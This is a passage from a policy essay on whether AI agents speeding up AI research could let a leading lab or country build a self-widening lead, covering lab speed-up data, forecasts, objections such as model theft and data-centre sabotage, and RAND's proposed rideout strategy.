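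The success rate allows a rough estimate of the speed-up. If agents finished 46% of the two-to-four-hour work instantly, people did the rest at their old pace, and nobody had to check the agents' work, the whole job would take 54% as long, making it about 1.9 times as fast. At the March rate of 23%, it would be 1.3 times as fast. The true gain is probably smaller, because people do check the work, experiments wait for computing power, and researchers tend to give agents the tasks that agents do well.

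OpenAI's earlier data, from September, had similar limits. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot, so the agents' contribution is hard to isolate. The agents did little high-level planning, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed a person to step in at least once.

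The agents are also expensive. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of AI a day. It also reports that OpenAI still describes humans as central to AI development. OpenAI has a commercial interest in showing that its agents work well, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, used the September release to warn of growing dangers and say he hoped the industry would slow down (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

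Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that in October Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment.

In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International. This sounded different from the October finding, but he may have meant any help from AI, while that finding was about whether overall progress had become faster. Both can be true if AI does much of the work but something else, such as the supply of chips, limits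 the speed of progress.

Some forecasters expect the loop to become much stronger soon. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. It also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one lab, so the forecast isn't separate proof that the loop exists.

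Even a large speedup from using AI in AI research widens the leader's lead only if it helps the leader more than its rivals. If every major lab gets agents that double its research speed, a six-month lead takes three months to close.

The lag of open-weight models is a rough check on whether the research loop is already widening the leaders' advantage. If it were, these models should be falling further behind. But most estimates of their general lag since 2023 are about three to four months, which does not look like a gap that doubles every year. The advantage could still be growing in ways these estimates miss, because the leading companies have unreleased models and three months of progress may now bring more improvement than it used to.

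### Objections to a self-widening lead

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to build AGI is in nobody's interest. They start from the view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. A side gets 4 points if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it alone holds back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the score for both racing to 1 because it makes catastrophes more likely.

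This change alone does not remove the incentive to race, since 1 is still better than 0 and 4 is better than 3. Their case therefore also depends on cooperation and deterrence, which could make a rival less likely to race, and on whether winning is worth 4. Winning is worth much less if the winner's lead soon disappears.

They doubt that a single step forward in AI would let a country dominate a rival. If AI improves through a series of levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The leader would have to get far ahead, and they give several reasons why this could be hard.

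Diminishing returns could keep an AI lead from reinforcing itself. Each improvement may take more data and computing power than the last, while a follower can save effort by distilling the leader's models. But AI could also find more efficient training methods, which would produce a better AI that finds still better methods. Suppose each new generation of AI takes three times as much research as the one before. If each generation also makes research twice as productive, the next one takes 1.5 times as long and progress slows down. If it makes research four times as productive, the next one takes three quarters as long and progress speeds up. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, and the answer could change as the easier discoveries run out.

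A rival could erase a lead at once by stealing the leading model. Experts generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a common five-level scale of cybersecurity, while only level 5 would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think companies are very unlikely to reach level 4 or 5 within a few months. If a lead doubles every year but a rival steals the leading model every year, the lead never gets very large. The thief still needs enough chips and skilled people to run and improve the model, so theft closes a gap in software faster than one in computing power.

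Slow progress in robotics is another obstacle. If military strength depends on having large numbers of drones and other weapons, even a highly capable AI needs factories to build them. This objection is strong for a war over territory but weaker if AI can find a way to disable an opponent's nuclear deterrent or command systems without mass production. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think, however, that this would require a very large lead.

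A rival that fears permanent domination might also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. This could stop AI development at a site almost immediately, and the leader currently can't rule it out. But the rival has to notice the danger in time. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that China would probably notice an AI take-off that lasted months or years. A much faster one might surprise China, while a much slower one might not give the United States a decisive advantage. If IAPS is right, such attacks could limit a lead that widens over months or years, but they could also start a war.

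These objections leave open the possibility that a lead in AI will widen. Diminishing returns weaken feedback, and theft speeds up diffusion. The robotics objection is instead that the leader couldn't quickly turn its advantage in AI into military power, even if the gap grew.

### Preparing for a rival's lead

In the RAND paper *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) suggest that the United States should prepare to withstand a rival's lead. They draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. In nuclear strategy, a country rides out an attack if it can absorb it and still respond.

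The strategy has two main parts. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient, so that an attack could not easily disrupt its progress. It would also develop ways to counter an opponent's AI-enabled weapons as they change. The aim is to avoid a disaster on the way to AGI and keep options open, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

Resilience is attractive because it doesn't depend on knowing whether feedback or diffusion is faster. It protects the country until it catches up if leads fade, and gives it more time if they compound. But defences that are adequate against a small lead may not be enough against one that keeps doubling.

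American defences also change slowly. Generous and colleagues point out that construction of the first Columbia-class nuclear submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that even modest changes to nuclear warheads typically take a decade. If AI speeds up weapons research, an opponent might find a weakness in such a system long before the United States could fix it.

In November 2025 they knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, but warned that a country that made one would keep it secret. They recommended preparing many different ways to retaliate, including some that the United States had developed but never deployed, so that no single discovery could defeat them all. They admitted this could set off a destabilising arms race.
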